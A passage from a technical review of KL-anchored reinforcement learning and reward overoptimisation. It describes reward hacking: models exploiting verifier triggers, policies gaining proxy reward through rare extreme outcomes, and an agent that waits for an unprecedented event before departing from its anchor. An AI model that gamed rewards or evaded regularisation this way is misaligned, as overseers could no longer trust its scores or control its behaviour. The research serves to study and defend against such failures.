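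That result is compatible with the theory. At a given KL, the anchored policy maximises *estimated* reward but not necessarily true reward, and early stopping also limits the KL.

Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend on their training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also discourages the policy from moving far from a recent version of itself, and they could not explain why this seemed to cause less overoptimisation than an explicit penalty. They left the explicit penalty out of their other experiments because it increased the gap between proxy and true reward. They also found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, so comparing policies at equal KL is fair only when the same method produced them.

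*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same curve in DPO and similar methods, which do not train a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true reward and found that Gao and colleagues' formula had half the error of a quadratic fit. DPO overoptimises even though it is derived from a KL-regularised objective, so including the penalty in the objective does not by itself prevent overoptimisation. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues gave no explicit law for the effect of the amount of comparison data, and treats that amount and the permitted divergence as separate budgets.

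Gao and colleagues' formula also suggests that collecting fresh human feedback during training helps. If training is split into k rounds, each covering an equal part of the distance d with a new reward model, the true reward ends up β·d·ln k higher than with a single round. This assumes that α and β stay the same and that distances add up from round to round, and it must fail for very large k.

### Random errors in automatic checking

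In mathematics and programming, a program can check each answer against a key or a set of tests and give a reward of 1 or 0. Such checkers also make mistakes. Let J be 1 minus the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers, minus the rate at which it rejects correct ones. For example, if it accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, J is 0.7, so a correct answer receives on average 0.7 more reward than a wrong one.

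Rad and colleagues analysed GRPO, a training method that compares each answer's reward with those of other answers to the same prompt. When errors are random and there is no KL penalty, the share of wrong answers shrinks towards zero if J is positive, grows until wrong answers take over if J is negative, and does not change systematically if J is zero. In their experiments on Python tasks, learning also changed direction at J = 0.

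By this analysis, noise with a positive J only slows learning, but the delay can be large. With a perfect checker, the remaining error eventually falls like 1/t² after t updates, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 3.2 times as many updates. If the checker sometimes rejects correct answers, the error falls like 1/t and the same improvement takes ten times as many. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that in the experiments, training at J = 0.3 reached scores of 14.6 to 16.0, compared with 20.8 under clean rewards.

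A KL penalty changes the final result as well as the speed. The exponential formula gives the odds of a correct answer as the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(J/λ). The table shows the final share of correct answers when the reference model answers correctly 20% of the time. These figures assume that training averages over many fresh checks and leave out GRPO's rescaling of rewards.

| λ | J = 1 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.4 | J = 0 | J = −0.2 |
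|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 50% | 36% | 20% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 89% | 65% | 20% | 8% |
| 0.1 | >99.9% | 99.6% | 93% | 20% | 3% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20% | 0% |

The penalty makes the loss of accuracy permanent when a checker is noisy but informative, but it limits the damage when the checker is misleading. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result in Rad and colleagues' theory, where training under a KL penalty settles at a point that depends on J, so longer training may not recover the lost accuracy. With a noisy but informative checker, the best response to a lower J is a smaller λ. This is the opposite of the earlier rule for errors that remain in the value estimates, because fresh checks average out the checker's noise.

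*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) added random errors to the rewards at the rates in the example above. One of its corrections subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7, so that correct answers again average 1 and wrong ones 0. For the exact anchored policy, this is equivalent to multiplying λ by 0.7. On average over six mathematics benchmarks, the corrected runs beat the uncorrected noisy run and came close to training with clean rewards. All the runs used the same KL settings, so the study does not measure the effect of the penalty.

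Other experiments leave the penalty's role just as unclear. Gupta and Joshi describe a study by El Mansouri and colleagues in which random reward errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The training combined a KL penalty with a fixed number of passes through the data and omitted clipping, the usual cap on how much an update can change an answer's probability. Restoring clipping in a short test recovered about 6 points, so the penalty was not responsible for the whole loss. To isolate the penalty's effect, an experiment would have to hold the checker's error rates fixed, vary λ, and compare true accuracy at equal KL, as Gao and colleagues did for learned rewards.

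The J = 0 column also helps check surprising results, because uninformative rewards should leave the reference model's accuracy unchanged. But in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. Proposed explanations include benchmark problems in Qwen's original training data and a side effect of clipping. A Qwen model that improves under noisy rewards is therefore weak evidence of robustness. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

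### Errors that repeat

Random errors average out only if the checker makes new ones each time. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) drew new random errors in its unit-test results every time a programming task came up, and measured the trained models with an error-free checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, the best score stayed within 2 points of the clean run when the errors affected up to 15% of whole groups of answers. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual answers lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. These tests don't cover a checker that always misses the same mistakes.

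*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes the general claim of robustness to noise. It used wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, so the model was rewarded for the same wrong answer each time it saw a question. Gupta and Joshi report an average drop in score across five mathematics benchmarks of 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys and 9.8 points when every key was wrong. Adaptive clipping and a method for choosing more informative samples did no better than plain GRPO. The study also argues that an earlier, more reassuring result came from a dataset in which many supposedly wrong keys were correct.

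### Errors that a model can exploit

The most harmful errors are those that a model can learn to trigger. In arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, a checker that also rewarded wrong answers containing the word "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the trigger was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The drop in accuracy depended on how much reward the trigger added and how often the model initially produced it.

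Under the anchored policy's formula, an answer's final share depends on how often the reference model already produces it. Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer 20% of the time and an exploit, a wrong answer that the checker accepts, 0.1% of the time. If the checker always accepts both, exact anchoring keeps them in their original ratio of 200 to 1, so 0.5% of the final answers are exploits. If the checker also rejects 10% of correct answers, the exploit earns a slightly higher average reward, and its final share rises to 1.3% at λ = 0.1 and 43% at λ = 0.02.

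The ratio can also favour the exploit. If the task is so hard that the reference model answers correctly only once in 10,000 attempts, exploits make up 87% of the final answers at λ = 0.1, even though the checker accepts every correct answer. Gupta and Joshi similarly report that when models can modify their own checker, hacking succeeds most easily where legitimate reward is scarce.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the same point about KL penalties in general. The penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model but not in which direction, because it doesn't depend on which answers are correct. It keeps exploits rare only when the reference model rarely produces them and the KL is small. If the reference model exploits the checker once in 1,000 answers, a policy within 0.1 nats of it can do so at most about 3.7% of the time, but one 6.9 nats away can do so every time.

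## When can a small divergence from the anchor still do great harm?

Suppose the driver's clone reverses the van into the canal with probability 0.000001. The agent does so with probability 0.01 and scales down its other actions in proportion. Its divergence from the clone is

0.01·ln(0.01/0.000001) + 0.99·ln(0.99/0.999999) ≈ 0.092 − 0.010 = 0.082 nats.

This is less than the van's divergence of 0.109 nats at λ = 1, where it takes the town centre with probability 0.40 instead of 0.20. The KL divergence weights each action's log-ratio by how often the agent takes the action, so an action the agent rarely takes adds little. If the clone drove into the canal once in a billion decisions instead of once in a million, the divergence would rise only to 0.151 nats.

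The divergence also depends only on the action probabilities, so a small KL doesn't limit how bad the worst action can be. If the accident loses 10,000 parcels, a 0.01 probability of it lowers the average by 100 parcels per decision. When true values span a range R, Pinsker's inequality implies that a policy's average true value can differ from the anchor's by at most R·√(KL/2). At 0.082 nats, this limit is 0.20R, which is 0.6 parcels if the best and worst actions differ by 3 parcels and about 2,000 if they differ by 10,000.

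### Light and heavy tails

When rewards have no clear upper or lower limit, the risk depends on how quickly extreme values become rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0. It is *light-tailed* if the probability falls at least as fast as some such exponential, as it does for the sub-Gaussian noise in the earlier bound. A Gaussian variable lands more than ten standard deviations above its mean about 8 times in 10²⁴ draws. A variable with Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, does so about once in 4,800 draws.

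*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies KL penalties when the proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. It shows that if V is light-tailed and the error makes U heavy-tailed under the anchor, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a divergence arbitrarily close to zero, but a true reward no better than the anchor's. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

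The proof constructs such policies by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of outcomes above t to c/t, while keeping their relative probabilities the same. These outcomes then contribute at least (c/t)·t = c to the average. The divergence is roughly (c/t)·ln(1/p), where p is the anchor's probability of exceeding t. If p = e^(−t), the logarithm equals t, so the divergence is about c nats however high the threshold. Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence shrinks towards zero as t increases.

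For example, suppose c = 50 and the probability of exceeding x is 1/x² for x above 1. The anchor's average is then 2.

| Threshold | Anchor's probability of exceeding it | New probability | New average | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.05 | 102 | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 0.005 | 102 | 0.061 |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.0005 | 102 | 0.0072 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.00005 | 102 | 0.0008 |

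If c grows slowly with t, the average grows without bound while the divergence still approaches zero. The average true reward barely changes, because a light-tailed variable's average must approach its original value as the divergence approaches zero. If V is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, a divergence of 0.0072 nats can change its average by at most 0.12 in either direction.

"Catastrophic" here means that the policy earns enormous proxy reward without improving the true reward, V. Actual disaster also requires V to have a heavy *lower* tail. Applying the same construction to −V then yields policies that stay close to the anchor but have arbitrarily low true reward.

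### When weaker anchoring helps

Kwa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for light-tailed error that is independent of true reward. In this case, weakening the penalty raises true reward without limit, provided true reward has no upper limit. The anchored policy reweights the anchor by exp(U/λ), where U is the sum of true reward V and error X, so the factor splits into exp(V/λ)·exp(X/λ). When V and X are independent under the anchor, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, and true reward rises exactly as if the agent had optimised it directly.

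Suppose the true reward V and the error X are Gaussian with standard deviations of 1 and 3. At λ = 0.5, the policy diverges from the anchor by 20 nats with the error and 2 nats without it, but the average true reward rises by 2 in both cases.

The published theorem needs stronger conditions than it lists. Its statement omits independence, which is mentioned in the surrounding text. Even with independence, light tails are not quite enough. If the error X has an exponential tail e^(−x) and the true reward V is a standard Gaussian, the average true reward rises by 1/λ only while λ is above 1. At λ = 1 the average of exp(X/λ) becomes infinite, and the gain never exceeds 1. The result holds for Gaussian error, whose tail falls faster than any exponential.

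Independence is the least realistic condition, and the result can fail when it is weakened. In a counterexample by Kwa and colleagues, the true reward V is a standard Gaussian, and the error averages zero at every value of V. The error has a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. Selecting for a very high proxy reward then picks mediocre outcomes with large errors. The limit of V is 1, because a higher V within that range still makes a high proxy reward more likely. The paper gives the limit as 0, but true reward stops improving in either case.

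Dependence between the reward model's error and the true reward could also explain why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall as training continued, even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed. Answers that the reward model misjudges by a large amount may have features that people dislike.

### What training would find

The heavy-tail theorem proves that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. If U has a heavy upper tail under the anchor, the anchor's average of exp(U/λ) is infinite for any fixed λ. There is then no best anchored policy, and the result depends on the training algorithm. Kwa and colleagues think proxy reward and divergence are more likely to both grow without limit than the divergence is to vanish. If both grow, true reward might improve.

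They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on the divergence. Using a toy model, they argue but do not prove that an agent that already earns a high proxy reward can earn more by making its rare exploits more extreme, and can stay within the cap by letting the quality of its ordinary answers fall. They do prove that a related kind of optimisation fails. If an agent accepts only outcomes above a proxy threshold, and the proxy's error is independent of the true reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then raising the threshold eventually returns true reward to the anchor's average. This happens because a very high proxy reward is then far more likely to come from an extreme error than from a very good outcome.

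To see whether scores from real reward models have heavy tails, Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 sequences generated by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on generated text looked roughly Gaussian, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

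Sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. The best one had a reward of 2.24, compared with an average of about −0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. (The paper prints the average without its minus sign, but its result is correct only if the average is negative.) The sequence was so improbable under Llama that using it 1% of the time would create a divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only 0.026. With the same divergence, choosing only from the best 1.6 in a million ordinary answers would raise a Gaussian reward by nearly five standard deviations.

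These results are evidence against catastrophic Goodhart in those two models, but they don't rule it out. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests light-tailed error but doesn't prove it. A model with a limited input length has finitely many possible rewards, so they can't strictly be heavy-tailed, and the relevant question is whether they behave like a heavy-tailed distribution up to very large values.

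### Heavy-tailed rewards in training

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect the training of a language model in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They made the rewards heavy-tailed by raising the absolute value of each score to a power and keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of answers. With a power of 8, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.004 and a score of 3 becomes 6,561. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the altered scores with GRPO for up to 1,500 steps and judged its answers with a stronger reward model.

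Under a KL penalty, the altered proxy reward kept rising while the judge's score rose and then collapsed. Under a *Rényi* penalty, the judge's score rose and then levelled off. The Rényi divergence of order 2 is the logarithm of the coverage coefficient C(π), and higher orders penalise large increases in probability even more. Raising the canal action's probability from 0.000001 to 0.01 produces a divergence of 4.6 nats at order 2, compared with 0.082 nats under KL. All four policies in the earlier threshold table have an order-2 divergence of about 7.8 nats, so a policy can no longer achieve the same gain with less divergence by switching to rarer and more extreme outcomes. The same pattern appeared in a second test, where the extreme scores came from weaknesses in a reward model instead of an artificial transformation.

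The study used a penalty weight of 1 for every divergence, so it does not show whether a stronger KL penalty would have prevented the collapse. The judge was also a reward model with its own errors. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the gain in proxy reward for tails that fall like exp(−x^θ), including heavy tails with θ below 1. The theorem does not cover power-law tails such as 1/x².

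The same paper gives an example that applies to noise in value estimates. An agent chooses among n equally good actions whose estimates have independent errors, each exceeding x with probability exp(−x^θ). With probability 1/ln n it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it chooses at random. For θ = 0.5, the chosen action's error exceeds the average error by about 8 when n is 1,000 and by about 15 when n is a million. The divergence from random choice is only 0.59 and 0.74 nats, respectively. As n increases, the excess grows without limit while the divergence stays below 1 nat, so no bound like the sub-Gaussian one holds here.

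### Do bounded rewards solve the problem?

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the reward distribution has no heavy tail, and the average reward can change by at most √(KL/2). *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) uses the estimated probability that an answer beats a reference answer as the reward, and attributes the stability of its training to this bound.

The limit has to apply to each outcome. If designers instead average the proxy reward first and then apply a function that levels off, they make the problem worse. Once extra reward adds almost nothing to the objective, the agent does best by reducing its divergence, and Kwa and colleagues note that true reward then returns to the anchor's level.

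Bounding rewards can also erase the difference between a bad outcome and a disastrous one. A trading agent whose rewards are limited to ±1 can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. If the van's penalty is capped at 10 parcels, driving into the canal is penalised no more than delivering 10 parcels late. An agent can also still exploit a bounded reward, as with the checker that rewarded the word "python".

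### How small departures add up

In a long task, small departures can also do harm by changing which states the agent reaches. Suppose that at each junction the driver has a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning into an alley with no way out, and the agent has a 1 in 100 chance. The divergence is 0.036 nats at each junction and zero in the alley, where only one action is available.

*State occupancy* is the share of time a policy spends in each state, with later steps discounted by γ. With γ = 0.99, the driver spends about 1% of the time in the alley and the agent about 50%. The agent's actions diverge from the driver's by an average of only 0.018 nats per step, but the KL divergence between the two state occupancies is 1.6 nats. If the proxy overrates being in the alley, the agent collects that false reward for the rest of the task but is penalised only at the junctions where it might turn.

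General guarantees weaken quickly as tasks get longer. *SAT* (2026), which concerns teams of language models trained in turn, includes a bound in which the penalty for shifting to different states is

(2γ/(1−γ)²) · A · √(KL/2).

A is the largest advantage of any action over the policy's average, and KL is the largest divergence in any state. With γ = 0.99 and A = 1, this term stays below 1 only if the divergence is less than about 5·10⁻⁹ nats in every state. This is a worst-case bound, and most tasks tolerate larger divergences.

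A penalty summed over the steps also favours departures concentrated in a few decisive places. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes this point about language models that earn reward when their final answers agree with the majority. If each changed token adds 1 nat to the penalty, changing a 5-token final answer adds 5 nats, while changing a 500-token chain of reasoning adds 500. The model can therefore learn to give the same answer every time while its reasoning still resembles the reference model's.

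### Penalising where the agent goes

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) propose penalising changes in occupancy instead of changes in action probabilities. They call a proxy reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with true reward over the states and actions that the anchor visits. *Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the anchor. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes under ordinary human driving. But in their simulations, self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the motorway slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could move freely.

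Let P and T be the policy's gains over the anchor in average proxy and true reward, each in standard deviations of that reward under the anchor. Let D be the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancies of state–action pairs, without the factor of ½ used earlier. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (P − √((1 − r²)·D))/r.

The proof standardises both rewards and subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy. Under the anchor, the remainder has mean zero and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the new policy is at most √((1 − r²)·D), and rearranging gives the bound. With r = 0.8, D = 0.25 and P = 0.4, true reward must rise by at least 0.125 standard deviations. With r = 0.5 and the same D and P, the bound is slightly negative, so it does not guarantee any improvement.

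No penalty on action probabilities alone can give a similar guarantee across all tasks. For any penalty in a broad family that includes KL, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task where a policy improves the penalised proxy but lowers true reward. In this task, the agent can stay in a good state or move permanently to a bad one with higher proxy reward. With γ = 0.99, raising the chance of leaving from 1% to 2% per step produces a KL divergence of only 0.004 nats in the good state but cuts the discounted time spent there by a third. At r = 0.5, a KL penalty would need a λ of about 250 standard deviations of the proxy reward to stop this change from improving the penalised proxy. The theorem fixes the penalty before choosing the task. A designer who knew the task could set λ high enough, but that would also prevent almost any useful change.

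### Tests of occupancy penalties

The experiments compared penalties in four simulated tasks and in language-model training. The table shows the median true reward over five runs at each penalty's best strength. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Anchor | No penalty | KL, actions | Chi-squared, actions | KL, occupancy | Chi-squared, occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
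| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Tomato-watering grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – | – |

Every penalty prevented the collapse seen without one. Penalising occupancy made the largest difference in glucose control, where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, stay close to the anchor's action probabilities and still take the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In that task, penalising occupancy instead of actions mattered much more than using chi-squared instead of KL. In the pandemic task, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on the occupancy of states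 alone.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best penalty strengths using the true reward, which a designer would not normally have. Occupancy divergences are also hard to compute, so the algorithm trains a second network to distinguish the agent's states and actions from the anchor's, and errors in that network can weaken the penalty.

For a language model that writes one answer to one prompt, action and occupancy penalties are the same, so the last row has no occupancy results. If each token counts as an action, the KL versions are still equal, because only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. They can differ when a model uses tools or holds a conversation, because the replies from the tool or user may be random. Kwa and colleagues point out that KL is still weak against heavy tails when it is measured on occupancy.

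### Replies to the occupancy bound

The guarantee can be too cautious to use. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that for any r between 0 and 1 there are tasks where some policy improves both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* calls the method's worst-case guarantee weak and instead maximises the lowest true reward consistent with the correlation. Its bound, in the same units, is

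T ≥ r·P − √(1 − r²)·√(D − P²).

With r = 0.8, D = 0.25 and P = 0.4, this guarantees a gain of 0.14 instead of 0.125. Squaring shows that the two bounds are positive in exactly the same cases, so the new one guarantees larger gains but does not certify any additional policies. In its experiments, the paper reports better worst-case returns than the occupancy-penalised agent achieved. Neither bound covers a policy that enters states or takes actions the anchor never does, because the correlation does not constrain rewards there.

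A single penalty strength λ may also fail to separate useful change from hacking. Suppose a better policy gains 10 units of proxy reward over the anchor at a penalised distance of 2, and a hacking policy gains 30 at a distance of 4. The better policy scores higher than the hacking policy only if λ is above 10, and higher than the anchor only if λ is below 5, so no value of λ makes the better policy score highest.

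Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, try to avoid this conflict by not using an anchor. When a new experience has a surprising reward, their agent simulates training with and without it. The agent then scores both resulting policies by its current estimates and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. If those estimates are within ε of the true returns for both policies, accepting an experience lowers the forecast true return by at most 2ε.

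In four grid worlds and three simulated-robot tasks, the method performed about as well as training on the true reward, while ordinary agents learned to hack the reward. The method needs initial data free of hacking, and most of the tests gave it the true rules of the environment for its simulations. The main comparison did not include an agent with an occupancy penalty, so it doesn't show which approach protects better against hacking.

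## What happens when the anchor itself is unreliable?

An anchor can fail in three ways. The demonstrator may choose badly, so even a perfect copy pulls the agent toward bad actions. The copy may give too much probability to actions the demonstrator avoids. The copy may also be overconfident, predicting a single action with near certainty in states where it has no data. Fixing one fault can make another worse.

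### Too much probability on an avoided action

In the earlier three-action state, where the agent overestimates C by 1.0, the anchor assigned A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. Suppose those are the demonstrator's true probabilities, and a less accurate copy assigns 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. The table shows the true value of each policy, with λ = 0.2 for the anchored ones.

| Anchor | Pure imitation | Anchored, C valued correctly | Anchored, C overestimated |
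|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.747 | 0.963 | 0.926 |
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.640 | 0.956 | 0.538 |

With correct estimates, the worse copy barely reduces the anchored agent's reward, because the value estimates lead it away from C. With the overestimate, the agent takes C 56% of the time and earns less than it would by imitation alone. Changing λ hardly helps; at the best setting, near λ = 1.4, the agent earns 0.644, only 0.004 more than by imitation alone.

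Behavioural cloning does little to stop the copy from taking actions the demonstrator never takes. In effect it minimises KL(demonstrator‖copy), which averages only over actions the demonstrator takes. If the copy takes some other action 20% of the time, 80% of its probability remains for the demonstrator's actions, and the divergence can be as low as ln(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats.

### Close to the copy, far from the demonstrator

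A common argument for KL regularisation as a safety measure is that the agent stays near the copy and the copy is near a trusted demonstrator, so the agent must stay near the demonstrator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that the conclusion doesn't follow. It would need a triangle inequality, the rule that the direct distance between two points is never more than the distance by way of a third, and the KL divergence doesn't obey one. Their proof takes two lines:

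1. Let the demonstrator never take a certain action, and let the copy and the agent both take it with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1.
2. Then KL(agent‖copy) is zero and KL(demonstrator‖copy) is −ln(1 − ε/2), which is below ε, but KL(agent‖demonstrator) is infinite.

With ε = 0.02, the copy of a driver who never reverses into the canal does so once in 100 decisions, and its divergence from the driver is 0.01 nats. An agent regularised towards this copy incurs no penalty for reversing into the canal at the same rate.

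The worse copy in the table shows the same effect with finite numbers. KL(demonstrator‖copy) is 0.18 nats and KL(agent‖copy) is 0.50, but KL(agent‖demonstrator) is 2.07.

### Simple behaviour in unprecedented situations

Cohen and colleagues prove a result that suggests a more careful copy and more data may not close this gap. They study a very careful kind of copy, a *Bayesian imitator*, which weights many candidate models of the demonstrator by their initial plausibility and by how well they predicted the recorded actions, then predicts with the weighted average. In their version, known as Solomonoff induction, the candidates are all the models that a computer program can express, and a program of n bits starts with a weight of 2⁻ⁿ.

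Let E be an event that has never happened before. The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any candidate model and write a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts the actions of a policy with near-maximal proxy reward.
2. The variant needs some extra code, Δ bits at most. This code must describe E, the proxy reward and the level of reward to aim for, and it includes a fixed amount for searching through policies.
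3. The variant's starting weight is therefore at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions, so no amount of recorded data can change their relative weight.
5. When E happens, the variants together hold at least a fraction 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator then gives each course of action at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-reward policy gives it, so the policy's divergence from the imitator is at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

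If Δ were 20 bits, the limit would be 13.9 nats. The published theorem divides by log 2 where its proof supports multiplying, so the published limit is about twice as large as necessary. The limit covers everything the agent does from then on and holds even if the demonstrator would never behave that way.

The agent can also imitate the copy, using none of its KL allowance, until a suitable event occurs, and then use the whole allowance. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and it does so extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching a given time step for the first time is an unprecedented event, and it is a simple one if the number of that step has a short description, as some enormous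 numbers do, such as 10 to the power of 1,000.

The theorem shows that a policy with high proxy reward exists within the allowance, but only assumes that such a policy is dangerous. One part of Δ is the length of a program that computes a number from the target reward and the imitator's probability for the whole history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this part is harder to interpret. They suggest choosing a target that keeps the program short, though this may mean accepting somewhat less reward.

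Limiting total variation distance, which measures how much probability has moved, may work less well than limiting KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only actions that are optimal for the proxy can become more likely than under the anchor, even if the anchor is the demonstrator itself. Moving 1% of the probability produces the same total variation distance whether it goes to a common action or to one the demonstrator never takes, whereas a finite KL divergence rules out any action the anchor never takes.

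### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect by training an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation with a student. Mixtral-8x7B, a general language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the anchor for the teacher's. After each reply from the student, a classifier rated how positive it sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

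The design of the network limited the agent to a total KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Cohen and colleagues had first tried a constant penalty per token, but once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty. A penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning anything.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing too, and the classifier rated each empty reply as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing used little more of the budget. The agent also switched from double to single spacing, which let it fit more turns into the conversation. With 10 nats, the agent and student both stayed silent only part of the time.

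In pairwise comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5-turbo judged the untrained Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat agent in 85% of cases and better than the 20-nat agent in 89%. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the conversation length to 512 tokens without raising the budget, empty turns stayed about as frequent at 10 nats and became more frequent at 20. The average divergence at 20 nats was then at most 0.04 nats per token, so a small per-token divergence can accompany a complete change in behaviour.

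The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an agent can incur a one-time regularisation penalty to push a predictive model into a simple pattern and then continue with little further penalty. It doesn't test the theorem, because Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator and the conversations contained no deliberately unprecedented event. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that the simplicity of silence doesn't come from its high reward, so the result doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies are simple.

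They also did not measure the agent's distance from the people who wrote Mixtral's training text. They argue that fewer than one in 22,000 (about e¹⁰) real conversations would contain such a silent teacher, so the 10-nat agent must be more than 10 nats from the human writers. This is plausible, but the calculation strictly applies only to a teacher who is always silent, and the 10-nat agent sometimes spoke. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. They discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

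### An anchor that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to anchor the agent to a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had designed for imitation alone. At each step, it does the following:

1. It ranks the candidate models by their current weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and the models above it.
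2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
3. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

In the three-action state, suppose the two remaining models are the demonstrator's true policy and the worse copy. The lowest probabilities that either model gives the three actions are 0.40, 0.40 and 0.01, so the imitator asks for help the remaining 19% of the time. An agent that always acts, anchored to these three probabilities with λ = 0.2, takes C 6% of the time and earns 0.917 instead of 0.538.

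As long as the true model is among those kept, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator does. The ratio of the agent's probability to the imitator's is therefore at least as large as its ratio to the demonstrator's, so any policy within b nats of the imitator is also within b nats of the demonstrator. An ordinary imitator doesn't guarantee this. The probability that the true model is never dropped is at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight.

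The price is a demonstrator who remains available. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that, with A actions, the cubes of the probability of asking, added up over all time, average at most

A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12).

Requests must therefore eventually become rare, but the bound can be very large. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 5·10¹².

A toy simulation did far better. The imitator started with about half a million candidate models and took over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Over 20 runs, no client left, and the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times in 32,768 steps. It asked on about 4% of the occasions when a client wanted a recommendation. However, the candidates included the true model, as the theorems require, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that this is often unrealistic.

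Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build such an anchor for a language model, so they could not test it. A group of separately trained models might stand in for the leading candidates, but the researchers hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility. Strict limits on unfamiliar behaviour may also prevent the agent from discovering strategies much better than the demonstrator's.

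### Overconfidence where there is no data

Unlike a clone built by counting, a neural-network clone can become more certain in states with no recordings. Robots can drift into such states. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns that low imitation error therefore doesn't guarantee success once a robot acts.

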